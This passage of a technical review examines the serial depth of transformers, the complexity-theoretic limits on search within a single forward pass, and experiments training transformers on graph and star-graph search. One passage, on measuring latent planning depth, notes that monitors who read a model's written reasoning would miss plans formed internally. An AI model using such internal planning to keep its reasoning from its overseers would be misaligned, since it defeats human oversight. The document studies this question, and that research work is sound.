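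The bounds are also loose. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of one circuit that performs the computation, and shallower ones may exist. They also wrote a program that calculates depth from a network's code. It misses some simplifications and gives a depth of 5,728 for the 1B model, 28% more than the calculation by hand.

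Later in 2026, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, which gives a much lower upper bound of 1,954 for the same network, Gemma 3 1B. They let each gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so they can merge several operations into one gate and carry two 16-bit numbers on one wire. They also run most of the normalisation alongside the matrix multiplications. Together, these changes reduce the depth of most layers from 169 to 73. They replace the polynomial limit on size with a fixed limit of 10^26 gates, because "polynomial" has a clear meaning only for a family of networks of increasing size.

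Sheffield and colleagues also give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), with both logarithms rounded up.

This formula gives about 5,300 for Gemma 3 27B, less than half of the earlier bound. A more detailed version gives about 900 for Leela, without smolgen. Width and text length appear only as logarithms, so most of the difference between the two figures comes from the number of layers.

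The depth count can be misleading. For example, each of the 61 layers in the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro contains two normalisation procedures that repeat the same small calculation many times. Across all layers, these procedures add 12,200 to the model's depth, but each one works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it couldn't carry out any part of a search. Sheffield and colleagues treat this as a flaw in their definition of depth.

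Serial depth has grown more slowly than the amount of computation models do per token. Across open-weight models, Sheffield and colleagues found that depth increases roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token. A model that does 16 times as much arithmetic per token would be only about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, they expect depth to double every three to four years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Scaling therefore increases a model's capacity to consider options in parallel much more than its capacity for long chains of dependent steps.

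### Learning the same subroutine twice

The remaining objection in *Searching for Search* was that a transformer's layers don't share weights, so it needs a separate copy of a subroutine for each stage that uses it. The attention and feed-forward matrices of one Leela layer contain about 3.9 million weights. If an evaluation function filled a whole layer and the search needed it at five successive stages, the copies would take up a third of the network.

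Training seems to produce duplicates when the subroutine is simple. Jenner and colleagues found 22 attention heads in Leela that focus on squares a knight's move away, 27 that do the same for bishops, and 29 for rooks. These heads are spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. Monroe and Chalmers found heads of the same kind in their own network, from the first layer to the last. But a knight's move is a fixed pattern, and Leela's input already lists, for each square, the squares that some piece could reach from it. An evaluation function would be harder to learn, so these heads are weak evidence that a network would learn several copies of one.

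Designers can also share weights between layers. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture behind Leela's transformers, in which every layer uses the same weights for the last step of the smolgen module. This step mixes stored attention patterns to suit the position on the board. The designers shared these weights to save parameters and speed up learning. Some newer designs reuse whole layers by running them repeatedly.

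The objection is much weaker for candidates that the network can consider in parallel, such as the moves Leela scores in its output stage. After the last layer, Leela uses the same weights for all 64 squares to convert each square's vector into two new ones, which represent the square as the start of a move and as its destination. It then multiplies every start vector by every destination vector to get 4,096 scores, one for each pair of squares, and discards the illegal moves. Leela therefore learns one scoring rule and applies it to all the candidate moves at once.

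At any one position, though, a layer sends only one vector through its weights, so to score ten candidates there in parallel, the network would need ten copies of the scoring rule. The order of the text therefore matters in a language model. If the question comes before the options, the model can score each option where it appears and only has to compare the scores at the end. If the question comes last, the model has already processed the options without it and has to do all the scoring in the few tokens that remain.

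An informal experiment tested this difference on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. The models had to name which of several options had the highest value. Each option consisted of an index and a shuffled list of digits, and its value was the digit at that index, counting from zero. For example, index 2 with the list 3, 1, 2 has the value 2. Each list had as many digits as there were options, and there were never any ties.

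The experimenter compared three settings. In the first, the model explained its reasoning before it answered. In the other two, it had to reply with a single letter, and the instructions came either before or after the options. Putting the instructions after the options was meant to force a search from memory, since a model is unlikely to look up the right digits before it reads the instructions that call for them. For single-letter replies, the experimenter measured how much probability the model gave to the correct letter compared with the other options.

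Both models did far better when they could write out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, GPT-3.5-turbo failed whether the instructions came first or last. GPT-4-turbo had some success when the instructions came first, but failed when they came last. This is what one would expect if GPT-4-turbo scored each option at its own position.

The evidence is weak, though. With the instructions last, GPT-4-turbo did almost as badly when asked for the value of a single option, which involves no comparison, as it did on the full task. It may have failed the full task because it couldn't look up a digit from memory, in which case the result is little evidence of whether it could have compared the options. The experiment also took only a day, and the experimenter did little to tune the prompts. But another researcher saw a similar effect when GPT-3.5-turbo had to apply a permutation several times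 within one pass. It did noticeably better when all of the instructions came before the problem.

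## Which search algorithms does complexity theory rule out?

Complexity theory studies how the resources a problem needs grow with the size of its input. Counts of bits and operations apply to one network at a time, and a larger network has higher limits, but complexity theory can show that no transformer of a certain kind solves a problem for every input size, whatever its weights. These results are mostly about problems rather than particular algorithms for solving them.

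### TC0

The most important class for transformers is TC0. It contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a depth that stays the same as the input grows and a number of gates that is polynomial in the input's length. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if enough of them are 1, so a single gate can tell whether most of 1,000 bits are 1. A circuit of the two-input gates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues used to measure depth would need at least ten layers to do this.

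Threshold circuits of constant depth can add, multiply and divide numbers, sort a list and find its largest entry. These operations are enough to compute everything in a transformer layer, including attention. If a circuit of depth c can compute one layer, a circuit of depth c × L can compute L layers, however long the text is.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays inside TC0, provided that the number of bits in each activation grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. This condition is realistic, since the base-2 logarithm of 128,000 tokens is about 17 and networks commonly use 16 bits. Without it, a single number with enough digits could store an entire search tree. The result covers one forward pass, and a model that writes out intermediate steps can exceed this limit.

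### Search problems above TC0

The simplest search problem that seems to lie outside TC0 is reachability, which asks whether a list of one-way connections between nodes contains a path from one given node to another. A program that was allowed to guess could answer this with very little memory. It would keep track of the current node and the number of steps taken, guess each next node, and answer yes if some series of guesses reached the target node. NL is the class of problems that such programs can solve with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length.

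Reachability is complete for NL, which means every other problem in NL can be translated into it with little computation. If a TC0 circuit could solve reachability, TC0 would contain all of NL. Most computer scientists think it doesn't, but nobody has proved this.

P is the larger class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and some kinds of search are complete for P. In 1985, John Reif proved that this is true of depth-first search when the program must try each node's neighbours in a listed order. The problem is to decide whether the search reaches one given node before another. The difficulty comes from the fixed order, since fast randomized parallel algorithms can find a valid depth-first search when any order is allowed.

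Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning under uncertainty is also complete for P. In a Markov decision process, each action leads to one of several states with known probabilities, and the planner wants the actions with the highest expected reward. This problem is hard to solve in parallel even if the input lists every state, but it is easy if each action has only one possible result. Because of this theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a network of limited depth to struggle with extensive planning in a single pass.

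Solving a two-player game is as hard as solving a Markov decision process when the graph of positions is listed in full. Programs that build endgame tablebases solve this kind of problem by working backward from checkmate.

TC0 excludes these problems only if it differs from P. That is a safer assumption than the one about reachability, because P contains NL, so TC0 could contain NL and still be smaller than P.

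The exclusion has been proved for some puzzles and games. In Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that Sokoban is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that chess on boards of any size, with more pieces on larger boards, is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

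A program can evaluate a TC0 circuit in polynomial time and with logarithmic memory, and theorems from the 1960s show that programs can solve strictly more problems with exponential time or with polynomial memory. The proofs use diagonalisation to construct a program with the larger limit. Given the code of any program with the smaller limit, it simulates that program on that code and gives the opposite answer, so it disagrees with every such program on at least one input.

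These proofs assume that a transformer uses the same weights for all board sizes. If each size could have its own weights, with no rule for producing them, the weights might contain answers that no program could compute in a reasonable time. As of August 2026, it was not known whether threshold circuits of this kind could play generalised chess perfectly.

Recent results justify some caution about the unproved exclusions. The exponential time hypothesis, a widely held conjecture, stated that finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of short conditions takes time exponential in n. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in 2026. In response, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he had lowered his confidence that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, from 97% to 95%. He raised it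 to 96% in November, when both companies proved an algebraic version of the conjecture that P differs from NP.

Work on classes closer to NL has also advanced. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a proof from OpenAI that random numbers don't let programs with logarithmic memory solve any more problems. None of these results settles whether TC0 contains NL.

### Joining paths

Even if reachability is outside TC0, a transformer needs only a few more layers to solve it as the graph grows, because it can join known paths end to end, a method called path doubling.

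For example, a chain of nine nodes has connections from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and so on up to 9. The network stores a set for each node, which initially contains the node itself and its direct neighbour. In each layer, the network expands every node's set by adding the members of the sets belonging to the nodes already in that set.

| After layer | Paths covered | Set of node 1 | Set of node 3 | Set of node 5 |
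|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 step | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| 1 | 2 steps | 1–3 | 3–5 | 5–7 |
| 2 | 4 steps | 1–5 | 3–7 | 5–9 |
| 3 | 8 steps | 1–9 | 3–9 | 5–9 |

In the second layer, node 1's set contains node 3, so it absorbs node 3's set and extends to node 5. In the third, it absorbs node 5's set, which already extends to node 9. Adding one step per layer would have taken seven layers instead of three. For a chain of 1,025 nodes, doubling takes ten layers, while adding one step per layer takes 1,023. With doubling, the number of layers is the base-2 logarithm of the path's length.

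Attention is well suited to this, because a position can use its current set to find the positions of the nodes in it, and then add up the sets stored there. But doubling needs more memory than breadth-first search from one starting node, because it stores an N-bit set for each of the N nodes, while breadth-first search stores only one set.

Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve connectivity in this way. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found the exact limit for a simplified transformer on graphs with two-way connections. With L layers, it can solve connectivity on every graph in which no two connected nodes are more than 3^L steps apart. If its weights are never negative, it must fail on some graph in which two connected nodes are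 3^L + 1 steps apart.

The reach triples because each attention layer multiplies three copies of its input, as queries, keys and values, and so joins three paths at once. Two layers are enough for the nine-node chain, since the first covers paths of three steps and the second covers paths of nine. However, each layer in the simplified model doubles the vector's length, because it appends its output to the vector instead of adding it.

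*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general result. It compares a transformer to a group of computers with little memory that work separately and exchange messages after each round. Each token acts as one computer, and the number of layers grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so transformers can implement known parallel algorithms.

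For a graph with N nodes and edges in total, a number of layers proportional to log N is enough for connectivity with two-way connections, and for one-way reachability and shortest paths. The width can grow as any small power of N for two-way connectivity, but the construction for one-way reachability and shortest paths needs a width slightly more than the square root of N. A real network might need more layers, because Sanford and colleagues let each feed-forward block compute any function of its vector.

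They also showed that, if a certain conjecture holds, a narrow transformer needs at least about log N layers to solve connectivity. The conjecture is that the group of computers needs about log N rounds to tell one large ring of nodes from two rings of half the size. A second conjecture, widely accepted but unproven, is that all these graph problems lie outside NC1, a class that contains TC0, and that constant-depth transformers therefore cannot solve them. Sanford and colleagues treat this second conjecture as settled.

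Doubling doesn't work for games. Two paths that meet always form a longer path, but in chess White can't join a plan for getting from position A to position B with a plan for getting from B to C, because Black may prevent the game from reaching B. White's strategy has to include a reply to each of Black's possible moves, and these replies may lead to many different positions. The same problem arises in a Markov decision process, where the outcomes of actions are random.

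### One step of a written search

Running an entire ordered depth-first search in one forward pass is hard, but choosing the next step is easy. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, published in November 2026, Xutao Ma and Somayeh Sojoudi studied a transformer that writes out its search one node at a time. The prompt lists the graph's edges, the target and the starting node. In each forward pass, the model writes an unvisited neighbour of the current node or, if there is none, the node it came from. It can use everything it has already written as a record of the search.

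A model with one layer needs to be very wide to do this. The start and end of an edge are separate tokens, and when the only layer applies attention, the end token's vector doesn't yet contain information about the start. The attention heads therefore can't pick out the edges that leave the current node, and have to bring information about all the edges to the final position. Ma and Sojoudi proved that the product of the number of heads, the width and the bits per number must grow at least in proportion to the number of edges, which is of order N² in a dense graph with N nodes.

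With two layers, this product needs to grow only as N log N, which for 1,000 nodes is about 10,000 instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. The first layer copies the start of each edge to the token for its end. The second layer has two heads, one for moving forward and one for backing up.

Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and D is a dead end. The model has written A, B, D, B.

- The forward head gives 2 points to each node that the current node leads to and subtracts 2 for each time a node appears in the text. D is the only node that B leads to, and it gets 2 − 2 = 0.
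- The backtracking head looks at all the moves into and out of B. It adds a point to each node that the search came from and subtracts one from each node that it went to. D gets 1 − 1 = 0 and A gets 1.

The model therefore goes back to A. The forward head then gives the unvisited C 2 points, more than the backtracking head can give any node, so the model writes C next.

Ma and Sojoudi then added look-ahead by path doubling. In a model with k layers, the first layer copies the ends of the edges, the second collects each node's neighbours, each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the reach of these sets, and the last layer chooses a move. The model can detect a target up to 1 + 2^(k−3) steps away, including the move to a neighbour. This is 2 steps with three layers, 9 with six and 129 with ten.

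The horizon limits how far ahead the model can check before each step, but not the length of the paths it can eventually find. Even the two-layer model finds any reachable target if it can write enough tokens. With ten layers, the model chooses a neighbour at most 128 steps from the target if there is one, and otherwise continues its ordinary depth-first search.

A long horizon doesn't guarantee a short search either. If two neighbours are both within range, the model takes the one with the lower number, even if the other is the target. Ma and Sojoudi also calculated the worst case for a stronger rule that always picks the neighbour closest to the target. Their transformer doesn't implement this rule. Even with this rule, a search of a graph with 1,000 reachable nodes may need about 14 moves for each step of the shortest path if the horizon is 129, and 998 if it is 1. In the worst case, a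 long dead end comes before the right branch in the list, and the target is one step beyond the horizon.

The look-ahead model would also be hard to fit into an existing network:

- **Width.** It uses about 19 numbers at each position for every node in the graph. Leela's width of 768 would be enough for 40 nodes, and Gemma 3 27B's width of 5,376 for about 280. A better design could use less, but an exact search needs at least one bit per node to record where it has been.
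- **Precision.** The sets are really counts of paths, and these multiply in every layer. For 100 nodes and ten layers, the proof allows for numbers of about 1,800 bits. A feed-forward block could avoid this by reducing each positive count to one.
- **Attention.** Every position must be able to read every other, as in Leela. In a language model, the token for an edge cannot use edges that come later in the text, so the result could depend on the order of the list.

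### Listed states and states defined by rules

All of these constructions work on an explicit graph, whose nodes and edges are all in the input, so each node has a place in the network's memory. In chess and Sokoban, the input is a single position and the rules define all the others. This makes the state space implicit, and usually much larger than the input.

A Sokoban puzzle with 50 open squares and six boxes has about 700 million states, which are the possible arrangements of the boxes and the worker. No solution needs more moves than there are states, so 30 rounds of doubling would be enough to find out whether a solution exists. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so the rounds would fit if each took one layer. But doubling stores one bit for every ordered pair of states, which comes to 4.9 × 10^17 bits, or about 61,000 TB. That is over 40 million times what Gemma's residual stream holds at each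 layer for a text of 128,000 tokens.

Breadth-first search on the same puzzle needs one bit per state to mark the states it has visited, or 87 megabytes. But it takes as many rounds as the solution has moves, which may be hundreds. The doubling algorithm saves rounds by using more memory, and in an implicit state space, memory runs out first. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states, so the doubling algorithm needs only one more round but four times as much memory.

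Parts of such a problem can still be explicit. Between pushes, the Sokoban worker walks around the boxes on a graph of at most 50 squares, so six rounds of doubling would show which boxes the worker can reach. A network with a position for every square could plausibly do that in one pass, even if it could not search through the arrangements of the boxes.

A search that looks a fixed number of steps ahead is also possible in principle. On an n × n chessboard, the number of positions four plies ahead grows only as a power of n, so a constant-depth circuit of polynomial size could generate them all and score them with a simple evaluation function. A full four-ply search of this kind is therefore in TC0. But even on an ordinary 8 × 8 board, the search has too many leaves for Leela to store, so an algorithm's being in TC0 doesn't mean that any existing network has room for it.

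### Finite networks and typical cases

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, while a real network has a fixed size and a maximum input length. The EXPTIME result for chess applies to ever larger boards, so it doesn't rule out any algorithm on the standard 64-square board. Ordinary chess has a finite number of positions, so a network could solve it at constant depth with a lookup table, and the only obstacle is that the table would be too large to fit in the network.

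The requirement for logarithmic depth is also easy to meet in practice. If each edge takes three tokens, a text of 128,000 tokens can describe a graph with about 42,700 edges, so a path that repeats no edge has at most that many steps. Doubling the path length 16 times covers 65,536 steps. Ma and Sojoudi's design uses one layer for each doubling and three others, for a total of 19, and Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers. A model of this size is therefore deep enough to solve reachability on any graph that fits into its context. Its width and the direction of its attention are more serious obstacles.

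Another objection is that completeness results concern the worst case. The proofs rely on specially constructed instances, and a network that fails on those may do well on the ones it is given in practice. For example, Ye and colleagues point out that in typical random graphs, nodes with many connections usually belong to the same large component, so a model can often tell whether two nodes are connected by counting their neighbours. This rule fails on a graph made of two separate chains, but the theorems don't rule out a network that uses such a rule and is right most of the time.

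Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, tried to derive a minimum error rate for particular sets of problems. They argued that a model must fail on a share of the problems when the search trees are deeper than some multiple of the model's number of layers, and that extra width doesn't help. They treated backtracking as bracket matching, because a search has to return to the most recent branch it left open. But TC0 circuits can match brackets, so the limit doesn't follow from Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, and Zhang and colleagues assumed it instead.

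Their experiments give it some support. They trained 54 transformers on written-out searches for Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Doubling the width at a fixed depth changed the best accuracy by less than one percentage point. Among medium and large models that encoded each token's absolute position, deep ones beat wide ones in all 18 comparisons, by up to 11 points. The gap shrank to less than one point with rotary position encoding, which depends only on the distance between tokens and is common in current language models. Much of depth's advantage in these tests may therefore have come from how the models handled positions.

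The table shows what a transformer can do in one forward pass. "Excluded" means no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the problem at every size. "Bounded depth" means the transformer can carry out only a limited number of steps. "Parallel form" means a different algorithm gets the same answer in few layers.

| Search | In one forward pass | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a list of candidates and choosing the best | Parallel form | Inside TC0 if the evaluation function is |
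| Breadth-first search on a listed graph | Parallel form | Path doubling, with layers growing as the logarithm of the path length; a fixed number of layers fails at some size if TC0 differs from NL |
| Shortest paths on a listed graph, as A* finds them | Parallel form | Logarithmic depth, but more width than two-way connectivity; A*'s own order of expansion takes many sequential steps |
| Depth-first search in a fixed order | Excluded | If TC0 differs from P; choosing one step of a written search takes two layers |
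| Planning in a Markov decision process | Excluded in general, bounded depth for a fixed number of steps | If TC0 differs from P |
| Minimax to a fixed depth, including alpha-beta and iterative deepening | Bounded depth | Inside TC0 for any constant depth, but the number of positions grows as b^d |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Bounded depth | Each simulation uses the results of earlier ones, so only a few fit in sequence |
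| Solving Sokoban puzzles of any size | Excluded | Proved for a single set of weights |
| Perfect play in generalised chess | Excluded | Proved for a single set of weights |

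## What do transformers learn when they are trained to search graphs?

Complexity theorists choose the weights of their transformers by hand, but real networks learn theirs by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the error on the training examples. Gradient descent can fail to find a solution that the network could represent, either because no series of small improvements leads to it or because a heuristic reduces the error sooner. Researchers study this by training transformers on graph puzzles, since they can generate as many examples as they like and control exactly how hard each one is.

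In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) gave a transformer a list of one-way connections between nodes that formed no loops, along with a start node and a goal node. The transformer had to name the next node on a path to the goal in one forward pass. Simple proofs have the same form. If mammals are warm-blooded and warm-blooded animals can shiver, the first step in proving that a mammal can shiver is to derive that it is warm-blooded, rather than some other fact about mammals that doesn't help the proof.

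They measured a puzzle's difficulty by its lookahead, the number of steps a search must cover before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. This is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. If the goal is seven steps away and the only wrong branch ends after two, the lookahead is two, because the search can rule out the wrong branch at that point.

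Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating training puzzles:

- **Naive.** The generator connects random pairs of nodes. Most of these puzzles have a lookahead of one or two, and longer ones become exponentially rarer.
- **Star.** Several chains of equal length lead away from the start node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The number of chains and their length vary.
- **Balanced.** The generator builds each puzzle to have a particular lookahead, makes all lookaheads equally common, and avoids patterns that would let a heuristic find the answer.

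The transformer had six layers, one attention head per layer and a hidden dimension of 16. Its vectors must be longer than 16 numbers, because they also contain a separate entry for each node label and each input position. Every token could attend to every other token. Each training run used 883 million puzzles with up to 41 nodes, which allows lookaheads of up to 20.

The network trained on naive puzzles did badly even at a lookahead of five, although its training data included puzzles with that lookahead. The one trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced puzzles but worse on naive ones. The one trained on balanced puzzles was almost perfect on all three kinds. Another network, trained only on balanced puzzles with lookaheads of up to 12, could also solve those with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but none with longer lookaheads.

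### The algorithm inside

To find out how the networks solved the puzzles, Saparov and colleagues set one attention weight at a time to zero or to a large value and checked whether the score of the network's answer fell. They worked back from the last layer to the first to identify the attention operations that mattered for a given puzzle. They then replaced node labels and erased positions in the input to see what information each operation depended on. This gave them a diagram of how information moved through the network.

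The diagrams matched path doubling. Each node has a set of nodes that it can reach or that can reach it, and each layer merged some of these sets. Saparov and colleagues counted a puzzle as explained only if an unbroken series of merges connected every node on the path to the final answer. They found such a series for almost all the puzzles they examined in the trained networks, but not in a network with random weights. The trained networks may also have used other methods, because the analysis discarded any operation that didn't fit the expected patterns.

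This is search in the sense used here, because the network follows many branches at once and its answer depends on which one connects the start to the goal.

The networks did not always merge the largest sets available. Six rounds of perfect doubling would cover 64 steps, but no puzzle of this size needed more than 20, so training didn't reward greater efficiency. That would explain why the network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 failed at 15, even though it had enough layers for much longer lookaheads.

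### Larger graphs

Saparov and colleagues next trained eight-layer networks on graphs of increasing size, with 14 random starting points for each size. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task fell toward zero. They then fixed the graph size at 31 nodes and trained larger networks. These reached an early plateau faster than small ones, but network size had no clear relationship to how much training was needed to get past it. Using the one-way attention and rotary position encoding of current language models didn't help either.

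They concluded that making transformers larger would not lead to robust search. The evidence is limited because these runs used 236 million puzzles, about a quarter as many as the successful 41-node runs, and some of the networks might have learned the task with more training. The networks were also tiny compared with language models, and the paper leaves open whether much larger ones would behave differently.

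Writing out the search didn't remove the difficulty. In one experiment, the network received a graph and a partly finished depth-first search, and had to add the next node. Networks with only three layers learned this at every graph size tested, which fits the theory that one step of a written search needs only a few layers. But learning became harder as the graphs grew. At 35 nodes, larger networks learned from fewer examples but used more computation in total. In a second experiment, the network alternated between choosing a visited node that still had unvisited neighbours and naming one of those neighbours. Larger graphs were again harder to learn, and using larger networks didn't help.

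Ma and Sojoudi proved that gradient descent can find their two-layer method for choosing the next step of a written search, but they set the first layer and part of the second by hand and trained the rest on relabelled copies of a single 16-node graph. The trained network worked on random graphs that it had not seen in training. However, one kind of state took about 500 times as long to learn as the others. In these states, the current node has an unvisited neighbour but also a connection back to the node that the search came from. For their deeper networks, which look ahead by path doubling, they proved only that suitable weights exist.

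### A star that transformers could not solve

A year before Saparov and colleagues presented their results, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) reported in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that transformers completely failed at a puzzle that looks easier. It uses only star graphs, such as one where two arms, 7–2–9–4 and 7–5–1–8, lead away from the start node 7. The network receives the six connections in random order and has to write the path from 7 to 4.

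Someone working forward from node 7 would have to follow both arms to see which one ends at 4. Working backward is simpler, because 4 connects only to 9, 9 leads back to 2, and 2 leads back to 7. Either way, the network only has to make a choice at the first step. After writing 2, it follows the connections to the end of the arm.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on this task, including GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and Mamba, a recurrent network that isn't a transformer. On test graphs with d arms, the networks' accuracy was about 1/d, the same as picking an arm at random. They had fitted as many as 200,000 training graphs perfectly, and those graphs had the same shape as the test graphs.

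The cause was the way language models train, which is to predict the next token at each position from the correct text so far. Given 7 and 2, the network can predict 9 by looking up the only connection that leads onward from 2. This works for every node except the first and involves no planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan called it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. To confirm that the networks used it, the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the start node as the first step. The networks followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

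Once a network has learned this shortcut, it can learn to plan only from predicting the first node. To predict that node, it has to trace the whole arm, and if it gets any step wrong, its answer is no better than a guess. If the network could use any of ten operations at each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations, and only one would give the right answer. Getting four of the five steps right wouldn't reduce the network's error. Bachmann and Nagarajan proved that under assumptions like these, the time needed to learn the task grows exponentially with the number of steps.

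The same networks learned the task when they had to write the path backward. Some also learned it on the easier graphs when the training input hid the correct path, so that they had to predict every node from the graph alone. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore attributed the failure to the training method and not the transformer. They expected similar failures in more complex tasks, such as writing a story whose ending depends on a backstory planned in advance, but they didn't test this.

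### Discovering a strategy and carrying it out

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) again used the star graph, this time to measure how many steps a model can plan without writing anything down. This matters because people who monitor AI models by reading their written reasoning would miss any plan a model makes internally. The model only had to name the first node on the correct arm. Each training run used graphs with a single arm length, m, which is also the number of steps the model has to trace back. The tests started at m = 3 because at m = 2 the answer is the node next to the goal.

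A random guess is right half the time with two arms but only a tenth of the time with ten. Xu and colleagues therefore converted accuracy into a skill score, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where k is the number of arms.

An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 on graphs with two arms and 0.67 on graphs with ten. The tests used graphs with two, three, four, five and ten arms, and a model counted as succeeding at a depth if it did clearly better than chance for at least one of these numbers of arms.

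| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on 100 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

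Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a particular task. The Qwen models are open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the number after the dash is their size in billions of parameters. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues instead put examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) and turned off its written reasoning. Its result therefore isn't directly comparable with the others, and they treat it as a lower bound on what training could achieve. Without examples, GPT-5.4 reached a depth of five.

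The small transformer's success at three steps is consistent with Bachmann and Nagarajan's results, because they mostly tested longer arms. It failed at four steps for every number of arms. Doubling or quadrupling its eight layers made no difference, and neither did adding attention heads or increasing its width.

A model first learned to name some neighbour of the start node, which gave it the same accuracy as guessing. Then it usually either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at chance. When the small transformer stayed at chance, it went on to memorise its training graphs. At five steps, Qwen 3-32B was almost perfect with four or five arms but at chance with two, three or ten. GPT-4o was almost perfect with every number of arms except four. There is no obvious reason why four arms should be harder than ten, so luck probably plays some part in whether a run finds the strategy. GPT-4o's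 limit is also less certain than the others because it was trained on so few graphs.

The models could carry out the strategy at greater depths than they could discover it. Models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance, but the best models trained on five steps could use the same strategy on arms of up to eight. When the arms were too long, 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's wrong answers were still nodes on the correct arm, as one would expect from a model that starts at the goal and stops before tracing all the way back.

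Two more experiments suggest that discovery was the main obstacle. Xu and colleagues first trained models to write the nodes from the goal back to the answer. All the Qwen models learned this in about 20 training updates and were nearly perfect on arms of 20 steps, while the small transformer failed at some combinations of depth and number of arms. They then trained the small transformer to write out the whole path and removed the written nodes one at a time, starting with the goal, until it gave only the answer. With two arms, it learned to trace six steps in one forward pass, twice as many as it had discovered by itself. With three or more arms, it still failed at four steps, so the network's capacity may also have been a limit there.

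Writing out the steps worked on star graphs, where each node on the way back to the start has only one possible predecessor, so the written path needs no exploration. Saparov and colleagues found that written search was still hard to learn, but their networks trained from scratch and had to explore graphs with choices and dead ends while keeping track of the nodes they had visited.

### Why a mixture of depths helps

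Saparov and colleagues' six-layer network could handle lookaheads of up to 20, while a network with 32 layers could not learn four steps on a star graph. Xu and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. The balanced puzzles include some with a lookahead of one. A network that has learned only to check the neighbours of the start node gets these right, so training reinforces that operation. Each further step of lookahead then requires the same operation once more. In the example with ten possible operations and five steps, a learner that could check each step separately would need at most 50 attempts instead of 100,000. If every puzzle has the same depth, learning the early steps doesn't improve the network's answers until it has also learned the last one.

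The two experiments also differed in that Saparov and colleagues used thousands of times as many graphs and let tokens attend in both directions. Frydenlund (2025) ran a more direct test in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, training small language-model transformers with ordinary one-way attention on new star graphs throughout. When the arm length was fixed and the goal was always at the end of an arm, the transformers failed even on graphs with nine nodes. Mixing arm lengths made the task learnable, as did letting the goal be any node on the arm during training, so that some goals were only one or two steps from the start.

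The Clever Hans cheat was still available in both of these experiments, so it cannot fully explain the original failure. Frydenlund argues that a network can learn the task if the training data splits the task into smaller versions of itself. Other changes worked for the same reason. Hiding some of the earlier nodes, or training the network to rank all the later nodes on the path, forces it to trace several connections at once. Training on certain branching trees even helped when the network was tested on stars, although training on the stars themselves had failed. However, all of these methods became less reliable as the number or length of the arms increased.

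One of Frydenlund's negative results suggests that the hard part is following an arm rather than choosing between arms. The network had to begin by listing the first and last node of every arm in pairs. It found the first nodes, which are next to the start, and the last nodes, which have only one connection, but in nearly every run it failed to match them. Once it had an arm's first node, it had no choices left to make, but it still could not follow the arm to its last node.

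The order of the connections also mattered, because a language model can use only earlier tokens when it processes each token. When Frydenlund listed each arm's connections in sequence, with connections from other arms mixed in between, some networks learned the task without any other change.

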